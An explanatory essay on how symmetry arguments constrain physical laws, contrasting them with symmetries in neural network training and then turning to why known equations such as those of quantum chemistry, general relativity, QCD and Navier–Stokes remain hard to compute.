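Dawid's appeal to earlier successes is subject to the selection effect. The Higgs boson is his best example, but SU(5) came from the same tradition and partly from the same people, so it should be counted too. He accepts that this kind of support depends on experiments elsewhere in the field. If physicists stopped testing theories, they would soon have no recent record for judging how far to trust the untested ones.

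## How did symmetry narrow the possible laws of physics?

Theorists often fail to think of alternatives to a theory, but occasionally they can prove that there are none under certain assumptions. Many of these proofs rely on symmetry. The laws of physics have a symmetry if they stay the same under some change, such as turning the whole laboratory to face another way. Requiring a symmetry can rule out most candidate laws before anyone makes a new measurement, which helps explain how a few physicists predicted so much from so little new data. But the conclusions depend on the assumptions, and one symmetry that almost every physicist took for granted turned out not to hold.

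### How a symmetry removes candidates

Suppose a physicist knows only that a body's energy of motion depends on squares and products of the three components of its velocity. The most general formula is

E = av_x² + bv_y² + cv_z² + dv_xv_y + ev_yv_z + fv_zv_x,

which has six numbers to measure. Now suppose that the energy cannot depend on which way the body is moving. A half-turn about the x axis reverses v_y and v_z, which flips the sign of the terms with d and f, so both numbers must be zero. A half-turn about the y axis eliminates e in the same way. A quarter-turn exchanges two of the squares, so a, b and c must be equal. The formula shrinks to E = av², and one measurement shows that a is half the mass.

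Norton (1994), in *Science and Certainty*, calls this kind of reasoning eliminative induction and compares it to a detective crossing suspects off a list. When a theory merely fits the data, another might fit just as well. Elimination rules out every rival on the list, so the main risk is that the correct theory was never on it. Norton therefore thinks the argument is strongest when the list is very long and the assumptions behind it are weak.

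His best example is from early quantum theory. In 1900 Max Planck explained the heat radiation of hot bodies with a formula whose derivation required energy to come in steps. Many physicists hoped for a less drastic theory, but in 1911 and 1912 Paul Ehrenfest and Henri Poincaré showed that none could work. They assumed that the radiation has many parts that exchange energy and settle into equilibrium, and the only experimental fact they used was that its total energy is finite. Together these require a jump in energy at the lowest level.

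### Noether's theorem

The mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that every continuous symmetry of the laws implies a conserved quantity. A symmetry is continuous if, like rotation, it can be applied in arbitrarily small steps. The theorem covers laws that follow from an action, a number calculated for each possible history of a system. Small changes to the actual history leave this number almost unchanged. The accepted fundamental laws all follow from an action.

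Laws that do not change with time imply that energy is conserved. Consider a body of mass m, speed v and acceleration a that moves along a line. Its potential energy V depends on its position x and perhaps also on the time t. Its total energy is ½mv² + V, which changes at the rate

mva + v(∂V/∂x) + ∂V/∂t.

The force on the body is −∂V/∂x, and by Newton's law this equals ma, so the first two terms cancel. This leaves ∂V/∂t, the rate at which the law changes with time. If the law doesn't change, the energy is constant. If gravity were 1% weaker at night, someone could lift a tonne of water ten metres then, let it fall by day, and get back about 1,000 joules more than the lift took, every day.

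Momentum is conserved because the laws are the same everywhere, and angular momentum is conserved because they are the same in every direction. A theorist who accepts these symmetries can ignore every theory that violates the conservation laws. However, people had evidence for energy conservation long before anyone derived it from a symmetry. Norton notes that the French Academy of Sciences stopped reviewing designs for perpetual motion machines in 1775.

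### From the electron's phase to electromagnetism

An electron's wave function ψ has a size and a phase at every point, like a clock hand with a length and a direction. The length determines how likely the electron is to be there. Turning all the hands by the same angle doesn't change any predictions. By Noether's theorem, this symmetry implies that electric charge is conserved.

Suppose instead that the angle α may differ from point to point, as a gauge symmetry allows. The wave function becomes e^(iα)ψ, where i is the square root of −1. The electron's equation contains the rate at which ψ changes from place to place, ∂ψ, and this becomes

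∂(e^(iα)ψ) = e^(iα)(∂ψ + i(∂α)ψ).

The last term was not in the original equation, so the equation has changed form. We can restore the original form by introducing a field A and replacing ∂ψ with ∂ψ + iAψ throughout (in units where the electron's charge is 1). If A changes to A − ∂α whenever the phase changes by α, the unwanted terms cancel.

The field must have four components, one for each dimension of space-time, the same number as the electromagnetic potential. The equation for A must also have the symmetry, so A can appear in it only in differences such as ∂_xA_y − ∂_yA_x, from which α drops out. The six differences are the three components of the electric field and the three of the magnetic field. The simplest equations for them that agree with special relativity are Maxwell's equations.

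This derivation needs more than the symmetry. An A that only reflected the choice of phases would also satisfy the requirement, but then all six differences would be zero and there would be no forces. The symmetry doesn't fix the strength of electromagnetism either. It also allows an extra term that would change the electron's strength as a magnet. Physicists leave this term out of the basic equation because the simpler version works.

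Hermann Weyl's 1929 symmetry argument explained electromagnetism, a force that Maxwell's equations had described more than sixty years earlier. Physicists could use the argument to make predictions once Yang and Mills had extended it to other forces. For example, the strong force acts on three kinds of charge, and the symmetry among them requires 3² − 1 = 8 force carriers, called gluons. Experimenters in Hamburg found the first direct evidence of gluons in 1979.

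### Lovelock's theorem

Einstein's equations for gravity can be written

R_μν − ½Rg_μν + Λg_μν = (8πG/c⁴)T_μν.

Here g_μν is the metric, R_μν and R describe the curvature of space and time, and T_μν describes the energy and momentum of matter. Λ is the cosmological constant, and a positive value makes the expansion of the universe speed up. In the early 1970s David Lovelock proved that, under certain assumptions, the left-hand side can have no other form, apart from an overall factor.

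| Assumption about the left-hand side | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| Space-time has four dimensions | No one has observed any others |
| It depends only on the metric | All bodies fall alike, which suggests that gravity is geometry |
| It contains no derivatives of the metric beyond the second | Higher ones usually make a theory unstable |
| It is automatically conserved | Energy and momentum are conserved |
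| It has the same form in all coordinates | Coordinates are only labels |

The reasons involving stability and conservation come from *n+1 formalism of f(Lovelock) gravity* (2017). *The Dynamics of Shape* (2011) gives another reason for stopping at second derivatives: the starting positions and speeds then determine what happens next, as in Newton's mechanics.

A simpler version of the argument assumes that the second derivatives are never squared or multiplied together. The only possible curvature terms are then R_μν and Rg_μν, and energy and momentum are conserved only if these terms appear in the ratio 1 to −½. Norton reports that Einstein argued this way in a 1923 book, and that the method grew out of the one he had used for the *Entwurf* theory. That earlier attempt failed because he had started from an extension of his 1912 theory, so the equations he considered did not include the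 right ones.

A theory can avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping any of its assumptions. *Testing General Relativity in Cosmology* (Ishak, 2018) sorts rival theories by the assumption they drop. Some add fields or dimensions, some use higher derivatives, and others let distant points affect each other directly or violate special relativity. *A Simple Proof of the Uniqueness of the Einstein Field Equation* (Curiel, 2016) replaces the limit on derivatives with the requirement that both sides of the equation have the same physical units. The proof works in any number of dimensions, but it does not allow a cosmological constant on the left side, so Curiel counts the constant as part of the energy on the right.

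The theorem does not determine the values of G and Λ, or even whether Λ is zero. Einstein introduced Λ in 1917 and later abandoned it. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If Λ is the cause, its value is about 10⁻⁵² per square metre.

### Weinberg's route through particles

Weinberg (1964), in *Photons and Gravitons in S-Matrix Theory*, derived part of Einstein's theory of gravity without mentioning curved space-time. He assumed that the graviton, a massless particle with a spin of 2ħ, carries gravity. He also assumed special relativity and some standard mathematical properties of the formulas for collisions.

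*Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) sets out the argument for gravity. Take any collision and suppose that it also gives off a graviton of very low energy. Describing how the graviton vibrates involves an arbitrary choice, which must not affect the result. This is possible only if

Σκp before the collision = Σκp after the collision,

where the sums run over all the particles, p is a particle's momentum and κ is the strength with which gravity acts on it. The total momentum Σp is conserved as well. Both conditions can hold in every possible collision only if κ is the same for all particles. Einstein had taken the equal fall of all bodies as his starting point, and here it is a conclusion. The same reasoning for photons shows that electric charge is conserved. For a massless particle with a spin of 3ħ or more, the condition is so strict that the particle cannot produce a long-range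 force at all.

In 1965 Weinberg went further and derived Einstein's equations, as *Out of Nowhere* (2020) recounts. These results also have less obvious premises. *Matter Couplings and Equivalence Principles for Soft Scalars* (2019) points out that the argument that all objects fall at the same rate assumes that three gravitons can interact as general relativity describes.

A graviton with a spin of 2ħ is also an assumption, but physicists can support it by eliminating the other possibilities. (Particles with half-integer spin, such as electrons, cannot carry a force of this kind.)

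| Spin of a massless carrier, in units of ħ | Force it would produce | Observation that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | attraction that does not bend light | starlight bends near the Sun |
| 1 | repulsion between masses | masses attract |
| 2 | attraction that bends light | none |
| 3 or more | no long-range force | gravity acts across the solar system |

The argument from symmetry still needs some facts about gravity. Pitts (2016), in *Historical and Philosophical Insights about General Relativity and Space-time from Particle Physics*, lists special relativity, stability and the bending of light as the main premises of such derivations. Before anyone had measured the bending, Mercury's orbit was the main evidence against Nordström's theory, in which the particle that carries gravity has no spin. *Progress and Gravity* (2019) argues that it was not rational to prefer Einstein's theory without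 the evidence from Mercury, and that it may not have been rational even with that evidence.

Pitts adds that the physical reasoning behind the *Entwurf* theory could in principle have led to the right equations. Later theorists succeeded with similar reasoning, mainly because they also excluded fields with negative energy, which would make empty space unstable. Their success is good evidence that Einstein's older laws contained most of what he needed, although physicists took decades to show it.

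They also had to assume that the graviton has no mass. Pitts thinks historians and philosophers have neglected the alternative, a graviton with a tiny mass. Around 1970 theorists concluded that even the smallest mass would either reduce the bending of light by a quarter or make the theory unstable. Since 2010 they have found versions that may avoid both problems, so a small mass is again considered possible. Gravitational-wave observations show that any mass must be below roughly 10⁻²³ electronvolts, but no experiment can show that it is exactly zero.

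### Can known laws predict the next one?

These theorems make precise Yudkowsky's idea, in *Einstein's Speed*, that physicists can infer the character of the next law from the known ones. Special relativity, conservation of energy and stability are features of the older laws, and together with a few facts about gravity they nearly determine Einstein's equations.

Norton gives a similar account in *Eliminative Induction as a Method of Discovery* (1995), arguing that Einstein found his way through a "chaos of possibilities" largely by elimination. But Norton puts more weight on the risk that a premise is false. A theorist may assume that a new law shares the character of known laws, but symmetry cannot guarantee that it does.

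### Nineteen numbers that symmetry does not fix

The Standard Model contains three gauge symmetries, but they leave about 19 free parameters for experimenters to measure.

| What the numbers describe | How many |
|---|---|
| Strengths of the three forces | 3 |
| Masses of the quarks | 6 |
| Masses of the electron, muon and tau | 3 |
| How the weak force mixes types of quark | 4 |
| The Higgs boson's mass and the Higgs field's value in empty space | 2 |
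| How differently the strong force treats matter and antimatter | 1 |

Neutrino masses add at least seven more numbers. The top quark is about 340,000 times as heavy as the electron, and no known symmetry explains why. The symmetries allow the last number in the table to be any angle, but experiments put it below about 10⁻¹⁰, so an effect that the symmetries allow seems to be absent. Physicists also had to learn from experiments which gauge symmetries to use and which particles exist.

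### The failure of mirror symmetry

Until 1956 nearly all physicists assumed that the mirror image of any physical process is also possible. But two particles puzzled them because they seemed identical, except that one decayed into two pions and the other into three. Mirror symmetry forbids a single particle from decaying in both ways. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang reviewed the evidence and found that experiments supported mirror symmetry for electromagnetism and the strong force, but that nobody had tested it for the weak force.

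Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues tested whether the weak force obeys mirror symmetry at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington in the winter of 1956–57. They cooled radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, so that a magnetic field could make most of its nuclei spin the same way. The nuclei decay through the weak force, and more electrons came out at one end of the spin axis than at the other. In a mirror beside the sample, the nuclei would spin the opposite way but the electrons would still favour the same end. If the weak force obeyed mirror symmetry, both versions would be possible, and equal numbers of electrons would come out at each end. The difference disappeared as the sample warmed and the nuclei lost their alignment.

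Wolfgang Pauli had been ready to bet a large sum that mirror symmetry would hold. He had relied on energy conservation when he correctly proposed the neutrino, and mirror symmetry must have looked just as safe. After mirror symmetry failed, many physicists assumed that the laws stay the same under a mirror reflection combined with an exchange of matter and antimatter. In 1964 James Cronin, Val Fitch and their colleagues found that this combined symmetry also fails, in about two of every thousand decays of a long-lived kaon.

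### Where the symmetries came from

Physicists found most of the successful symmetries in laws that already summarised experiments. According to Norton, Einstein found special relativity encoded in the electrodynamics of Maxwell and Lorentz, which drew on a century of results about electricity and magnetism. Maxwell first relied on a mechanical picture of tiny vortices rather than a symmetry, and physicists later discarded the picture but kept his equations (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*). Weyl found gauge symmetry in the same equations. Physicists had known since Galileo and Newton that all bodies fall at the same rate. They gave the weak force a gauge symmetry that treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently because Wu's experiment and later ones showed that nature does.

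## Do the symmetries of neural networks do the same work?

Neural networks have many symmetries, but most of them help researchers much less than symmetries help physicists. A parameter-space symmetry is a change to a network's parameters that leaves the function it computes unchanged. It shows that many sets of parameters give the same function, but not which function training will find or which design will work better. Symmetries of the data are more like those in physics. For example, a molecule has the same energy whichever way it faces, and a researcher who builds this fact into a network rules out most of the functions the network could otherwise learn.

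### Different weights, same function

The simplest networks have one layer of hidden units between input and output. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. The output is the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. The order of a sum doesn't matter, so rearranging the units, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways to arrange n units, so ten units have 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements, and a hundred have about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷.

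*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many other symmetries, some of which depend on the fixed function each unit applies. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Any positive factor c works in place of 2, because max(0, cz) = c × max(0, z).

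Linear layers apply no such function. Two in a row compute W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. For any invertible matrix G,

(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

If h units connect the layers, G has h² free entries. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has similar pairs of matrices in its attention layers, which determine how much each word affects the others. With h = 64, a common size, G has 4,096 free entries for each pair.

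### A network with two weights

The network f(x) = abx has only two weights, and doubling a while halving b leaves it unchanged. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with the correct answer 1, so that the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Write r for the error ab − 1. Gradient flow, the idealisation of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the weights at the rates da/dt = −rb and db/dt = −ra. Therefore

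d(a² − b²)/dt = 2a(−rb) − 2b(−ra) = 0.

If training starts from a = 2 and b = 1, a² − b² stays at 3. Training ends when ab = 1, and the only positive weights that meet both conditions are a ≈ 1.82 and b ≈ 0.55. One can therefore predict the final weights without training the network.

Real training takes steps of a finite size η. A step changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra, which gives

(a − ηrb)² − (b − ηra)² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²r²).

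The terms proportional to η cancel, but those proportional to η² do not, so a² − b² changes at every step until the error is zero.

| Step size | Final a | Final b | Final a² − b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely small | 1.82 | 0.55 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 0.55 | 2.96 |
| 0.6 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

All three runs learn the same function, f(x) = x.

The largest step changes the result so much because it is too big for gradient descent to settle at 1.82 and 0.55. The largest curvature of the loss there is a² + b² = 3.61, and gradient descent is stable only where the curvature is at most 2/η, which is 3.33 for a step of 0.6. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) studies training near this limit, where the weights oscillate. It shows that in this two-weight network the oscillations push a² − b² towards zero but usually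 die out before reaching it.

### Conserved quantities in larger networks

In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) traced several already known conserved quantities in training to symmetries. Two of their examples involve common network components: batch normalisation, which rescales a unit's values to a standard spread, and softmax, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities.

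| Part of the network | Change that leaves the function the same | Constant under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Any hidden layer | reorder the units | nothing, because the change is not continuous |
| ReLU unit | multiply incoming weights by c, divide outgoing ones by c | sum of squared incoming weights minus sum of squared outgoing ones |
| Two linear layers joined by h units | insert G and G⁻¹ | usually h(h + 1)/2 quantities similar to a² − b² |
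| Weights before batch normalisation | multiply a unit's weights by c | sum of their squares |
| Weights before softmax | add the same number to all the weights from one input | sum of those weights |

Kunin and colleagues also derived how these quantities drift in realistic training, which uses finite steps and often weight decay, a technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Their formulas closely matched the training of VGG-16, an image-recognition network with more than 14 million weights. In one version of the network, the formulas could describe 12,751 combinations of weights, fewer than one per thousand weights. The formulas for squared weights also require the size of the gradients throughout training, which researchers learn only by training the network. The formula for the sums before softmax doesn't, because those sums shrink at a rate that depends only on the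 weight decay.

Noether's theorem does not directly apply here because gradient flow does not follow from an action. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives a replacement. At each point in parameter space, a continuous symmetry moves the parameters in some direction. The symmetry gives a conserved quantity only if these directions form the gradient of some function, and that function is the conserved quantity. Conversely, every conserved quantity corresponds to a symmetry, at least locally. These results concern quantities that stay constant whatever the training data, and they assume smooth networks, so they don't directly cover ReLU networks.

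Their example is a pair of linear layers with 2 × 2 matrices, which has four independent symmetries but only three conserved quantities. The remaining symmetry rotates the weights in a loop, back to where they started. It has no matching conserved quantity, because that quantity would have to increase all the way round the loop and still return to its original value.

Nguyen and Montúfar also trained a small language model on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps without weight decay. Many of the supposedly constant combinations drifted less than similar combinations that no symmetry protects, but in some parts of two layers this was true only for the first 5,000 steps.

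Symmetry in the training data does not usually add conserved quantities. Galley, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026), in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, prove that it adds none for almost any starting weights if the data has finitely many symmetries and the loss belongs to a class that includes a standard classification loss. With squared error, it can add some in certain networks, including linear ones.

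### Why physical symmetries narrow more

Requiring a body's kinetic energy to be the same in every direction of motion reduced the unknown numbers in its formula from six to one. A ReLU network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 outputs has two million weights. Its rescaling symmetry lets a researcher fix one weight per hidden unit, but the researcher still has to find the other 1,999,000 by training.

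Counting networks that differ only in the order of their 1,000 hidden units as one network divides the number of distinct networks by 1,000!, a reduction of about 8,500 bits. This removes only duplicates, of right and wrong functions alike, so it brings a researcher no closer to the right function. In Yudkowsky's argument, a much smaller reduction of 27 bits picked out a theory because it eliminated wrong ones.

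Gauge symmetry is the closest counterpart in physics to these network symmetries, because it also means that different descriptions represent the same thing. It was still very useful to physicists because they did not know the equations for the weak and strong forces and could reject candidate equations that lacked the symmetry. A machine-learning researcher, by contrast, writes down the network's equations first and then works out their symmetries. Both good and bad designs have these symmetries, so finding them provides little evidence about whether a design is good.

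### Where parameter symmetries help

Equivalent networks can still behave differently in training. In the two-weight example, the weights 2 and 1 give the same function as 4 and ½, but the squared length of the gradient, r²(a² + b²), is 5r² for the first pair and 16.25r² for the second. A method called teleportation moves a network to an equivalent set of weights where the gradient is larger. Other methods balance incoming and outgoing weights, or change the training rule so that rescaling makes no difference. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which teleportation and balancing sped up training and sometimes improved accuracy on new data. These uses of symmetry can reduce the compute needed for a training run, but they don't predict how good its result will be.

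Symmetries also matter when researchers merge networks by averaging their weights. The function f(x) = x can be written as max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which is a network of two ReLU units with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1. Swapping the units changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the merged network always outputs zero. Putting the units in the same order before averaging solves the problem. Zhao and colleagues report that real networks are also easier to merge by averaging once researchers have removed the reordering and rescaling symmetries.

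The strongest counter-evidence is that conserved quantities can affect which function a network learns. Consider f(x₁, x₂) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, trained on a single example with both inputs equal to 1 and the correct answer 1. Any weights with a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1 fit it perfectly. Write p for either product ab and h for the matching a² − b². Under gradient flow,

dp/dt = −r(a² + b²) = −r√(h² + 4p²).

If b₁ and b₂ start at zero and a₁ and a₂ do not, the solution is p = (h/2) sinh(2s), where s depends on time but is the same for both products. The products therefore stay in the same ratio as the two conserved quantities. If these are equal, the network learns ½x₁ + ½x₂. If they are 3 and 1, it learns ¾x₁ + ¼x₂. Both functions fit the training example, but when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first gives ½ and the second gives ¾.

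But the starting weights set those quantities, and a researcher cannot tell from the symmetry which starting weights suit a task. Choosing between ½ and ¾ requires an experiment or other knowledge of the task.

Batch normalisation provides the result most like a prediction in physics. Multiplying a unit's weights by a positive constant doesn't change the network's output, so the gradient is always at right angles to the weights, and each finite step makes them slightly longer, while weight decay makes them shorter. Kunin and colleagues show that once these effects balance, the weights turn by about √(2ηλ) radians per step, whatever the data, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, that is about a quarter of a degree. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) compares the effect of normalisation to that of RMSProp, a training rule that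 adjusts its own step sizes, and links it to the efficiency of modern networks. The √(2ηλ) formula gives only the speed at which the weights turn, so choosing η and λ well still takes experiments or a separate theory of hyperparameters.

### Symmetries of the data

A network f is equivariant if changing its input changes its output in the corresponding way. For a change g, such as a rotation, this means

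f(g·x) = g·f(x).

Convolutional networks, long used for images, are roughly equivariant to shifts. Suppose a linear layer turns one image of 32 by 32 pixels into another. It has 1,024² = 1,048,576 weights if every pair of input and output pixels has its own. If shifting the input must shift the output equally, each weight can depend only on the relative position of the two pixels. That leaves 1,024 distinct weights if the image wraps around at its edges. Convolutional layers usually also assume that only nearby pixels matter, and a neighbourhood of three by three pixels leaves nine weights.

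This is the same kind of elimination that physicists use, because it removes functions and not just duplicates. It carries the same risk that the assumed symmetry is false, as mirror symmetry was for the weak force. For instance, a network that ignores rotations cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

When the symmetry does hold, the network needs less data because it doesn't have to learn the symmetry from examples. The alternative, data augmentation, is to train an ordinary network on rotated or shifted copies of the data. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on simulated collisions between rigid objects. An equivariant transformer learned more from limited data than an ordinary one, but the ordinary one caught up when it was trained with augmentation and enough passes over the data.

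### Does the advantage last at large scale?

Many researchers expect large networks to learn symmetries by themselves, given enough data and compute. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more compute tend to outperform methods with built-in human knowledge. Brehmer and colleagues note that the developers of a leading protein-folding model chose augmentation over an equivariant design in 2024.

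Their own results point the other way. They varied training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, and the equivariant transformer had a lower loss at every budget, by a similar factor each time. But they counted theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. Leading language models also use more than a million times as much compute as the largest run.

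Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grows with scale. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. For each design they fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss to the compute C:

L = F × C^(−γ),

where F and γ are fitted numbers. A better F reduces the loss by the same factor at every scale, while a better γ widens the gap as compute increases. If one design had γ = 0.2 and another 0.3, a thousand times more compute would divide their losses by about 4 and 8. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that γ was higher for equivariant networks, and highest for those with the most detailed geometric representations. This held for training time as well as for operations. Adding a penalty to the loss for breaking the symmetry did not give the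 same benefit.

This is good evidence that equivariance can remain useful as networks grow, but it comes from one task and from models small enough to fit on a single 40-gigabyte chip. The designs also differed in ways other than symmetry, and the ordinary network was not a transformer, because training transformers on this task was unstable. Neither experiment shows what would happen at the largest scales. Brehmer and colleagues say the effect of equivariance on scaling will remain an empirical question until there is a full theory of scaling laws. So even though the symmetry was exact and known, researchers had to train the networks to find out how much it helped.

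Language has no symmetry as exact as the rotation of a molecule. A transformer with no information about word order treats its input as an unordered collection, which suits a set of objects but would make "dog bites man" the same as "man bites dog". Developers of language models therefore add the position of each word, which breaks the symmetry under reordering. A sentence means only roughly the same thing wherever it appears in a document, because its meaning often depends on what came before.

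## If the equations are known, why can the outcome not simply be calculated?

In 1929 Paul Dirac wrote that physicists now knew all the laws behind chemistry and a large part of physics, and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly "leads to equations much too complicated to be soluble". Similarly, machine-learning researchers write the rules of training themselves but usually have to train a network to find out how well it will perform. Physicists can at least sometimes calculate a result they cannot measure, but calculating a training run exactly means carrying it out, so the calculation takes as much computing as the experiment.

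### Why 300 particles are too many

Some particles have two possible states. The spin of an electron held in place, for example, can point up or down. Two coins on a table can be described by saying which side each one shows, but a quantum wave function assigns a number to every combination of the particles' states. Two electrons have four combinations, three have eight, and n have 2ⁿ.

| Particles | Numbers in the wave function | Memory at 16 bytes per number |
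|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 17 gigabytes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 18 petabytes |
| 300 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | impossible |

The visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could write down the wave function for 300 particles even with one number on every atom. Yet 300 particles is not many, since a single caffeine molecule has 102 electrons. Those electrons can also move around, which adds far more combinations.

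Dirac called for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complex atoms without too much computation, and chemists now have many. One of the most widely used is density functional theory, which Walter Kohn and his colleagues developed in the 1960s. It replaces the wave function with the density of electrons at each point in ordinary space. Pierre Hohenberg and Kohn proved that this density determines, in principle, a molecule's lowest energy. But nobody knows the exact formula for calculating the energy from the density, so chemists use approximate ones, many of which contain numbers fitted to measurements.

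Such methods work well for many materials but less well where electrons strongly affect one another. The 2011 calculation for twisted graphene, for example, left out the forces between electrons, so it could predict the magic angle but not the superconductivity.

### Merging black holes

Einstein completed his equations in 1915, but nobody simulated two black holes orbiting and merging until 2005. Without an exact solution, physicists have to divide space into a grid and advance the metric in small time steps. Susan Hahn and Richard Lindquist first tried this in 1964. Decades later, programs for orbiting black holes still tended to crash before the holes completed an orbit.

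Faster computers alone would not have solved this problem. Four of Einstein's ten equations are constraints, conditions that the metric must satisfy at every moment. An exact solution that satisfies them at the start will always satisfy them. But a computer makes small errors, and in many versions of the equations the resulting violation grows exponentially. An error of one part in 10¹⁵ that keeps doubling becomes as large as the quantity itself after 50 doublings. Ten times the precision would delay this by only three or four doublings.

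Frans Pretorius succeeded by changing the form of the equations. He chose coordinates in which they resemble ordinary wave equations, and he left out the inside of each black hole, since nothing there can affect the outside. He also added terms proportional to the violation, C. Roughly speaking, they make C change at the rate

dC/dt = −κC,

where κ is a positive number, so the violation dies away. In an exact solution C is zero, and the extra terms have no effect. Pretorius could then follow two equal black holes through one orbit, their merger and the settling of the new black hole. He estimated that about 5% of their mass turned into gravitational waves. Within months, two other groups succeeded with a different method.

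This is a good example of insight solving a problem that more data could not have solved. The ideas came without any new measurement of gravity, and they led to predictions ten years before LIGO detected a merger. But Pretorius also needed a powerful computer, so insight alone would not have been enough in 1915.

### The mass of the proton

A proton consists of two up quarks and a down quark, whose masses account for only about 1% of the proton's mass. The rest comes from the energy of the quarks and of the gluons that bind them. Physicists have had the theory of this binding, quantum chromodynamics, since 1973.

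Physicists usually calculate with such theories by adding up terms that contain higher and higher powers of the force's strength. For electromagnetism, that strength is about 1/137, so each term tends to be much smaller than the one before. Inside a proton, the strong force has a strength of around 1, so the later terms don't shrink.

In 1974 Kenneth Wilson proposed replacing space and time with a grid. A grid with 32 points along each direction of space and 64 in time has about two million points. Each point has four links to its neighbours, and the gluon field on each link is described by eight numbers, so a single state of the field contains about 67 million numbers. A computer generates many such states at random, with probabilities calculated from the theory, and averages over them. Halving the random error takes four times as many states. Physicists must also repeat the calculation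 on finer grids to estimate the result for continuous space.

Stephan Dürr, Zoltan Fodor and colleagues finally did this convincingly in 2008, using supercomputers in Germany and France. They calculated the average mass of the proton and neutron as 936 MeV, with an uncertainty of about 33 MeV. The measured value is 939 MeV. The theory has free parameters, so they first had to use the measured masses of three other particles to set the quark masses and the overall scale.

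Experimenters already knew the proton's mass to better than one part in ten million, so the calculation was a test of the theory. It showed that quantum chromodynamics accounts for most of the mass of ordinary matter.

Proving that a theory is mathematically sound does not make it easier to calculate with. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind quantum chromodynamics, is free of contradictions. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists accepted the result in November. The physicist Edward Witten called the proof a very important milestone but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work.

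### Turbulence

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, the main equation is

∂v/∂t + (v·∇)v = −∇p + ν∇²v + f,

where v is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The term (v·∇)v describes how the flow carries itself along. It lets large eddies break up into smaller ones, until viscosity smooths out the smallest.

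A simulation has to cover all of these sizes. Their range depends on the Reynolds number, Re, which is the speed of the flow times the size of the object, divided by the viscosity. The largest eddies are roughly Re^(3/4) times as wide as the smallest, so a three-dimensional grid needs about Re^(9/4) points. For an airliner's wing, Re is around 5 × 10⁷, so the grid needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ points. Storing the velocity and pressure at each point would take about seven exabytes, far more than any supercomputer's memory. The number of time steps also grows with Re, so doubling the speed of the flow requires about eight times as much computation.

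Engineers therefore simulate only the larger eddies or the average flow. They represent the rest with formulas whose constants come from experiments, and they check the results in wind tunnels.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have settled whether a smooth flow governed by these equations can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving this problem. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found that a fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity if a suitable smooth force acts on it. The official problem allows such a force. The agents took about 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

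The claim is probably correct, but mathematicians have not finished reviewing it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the institute described the problem as having "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review. The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

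Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean proof differs from the written one. For example, the written proof controls a quantity with four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result needs five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but it cannot confirm that the written argument is correct. They do not claim that the written argument is wrong.

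The case with no outside force is less settled. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed that a singularity can form there too. They had not yet released a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, so other mathematicians could not fully verify the claim.

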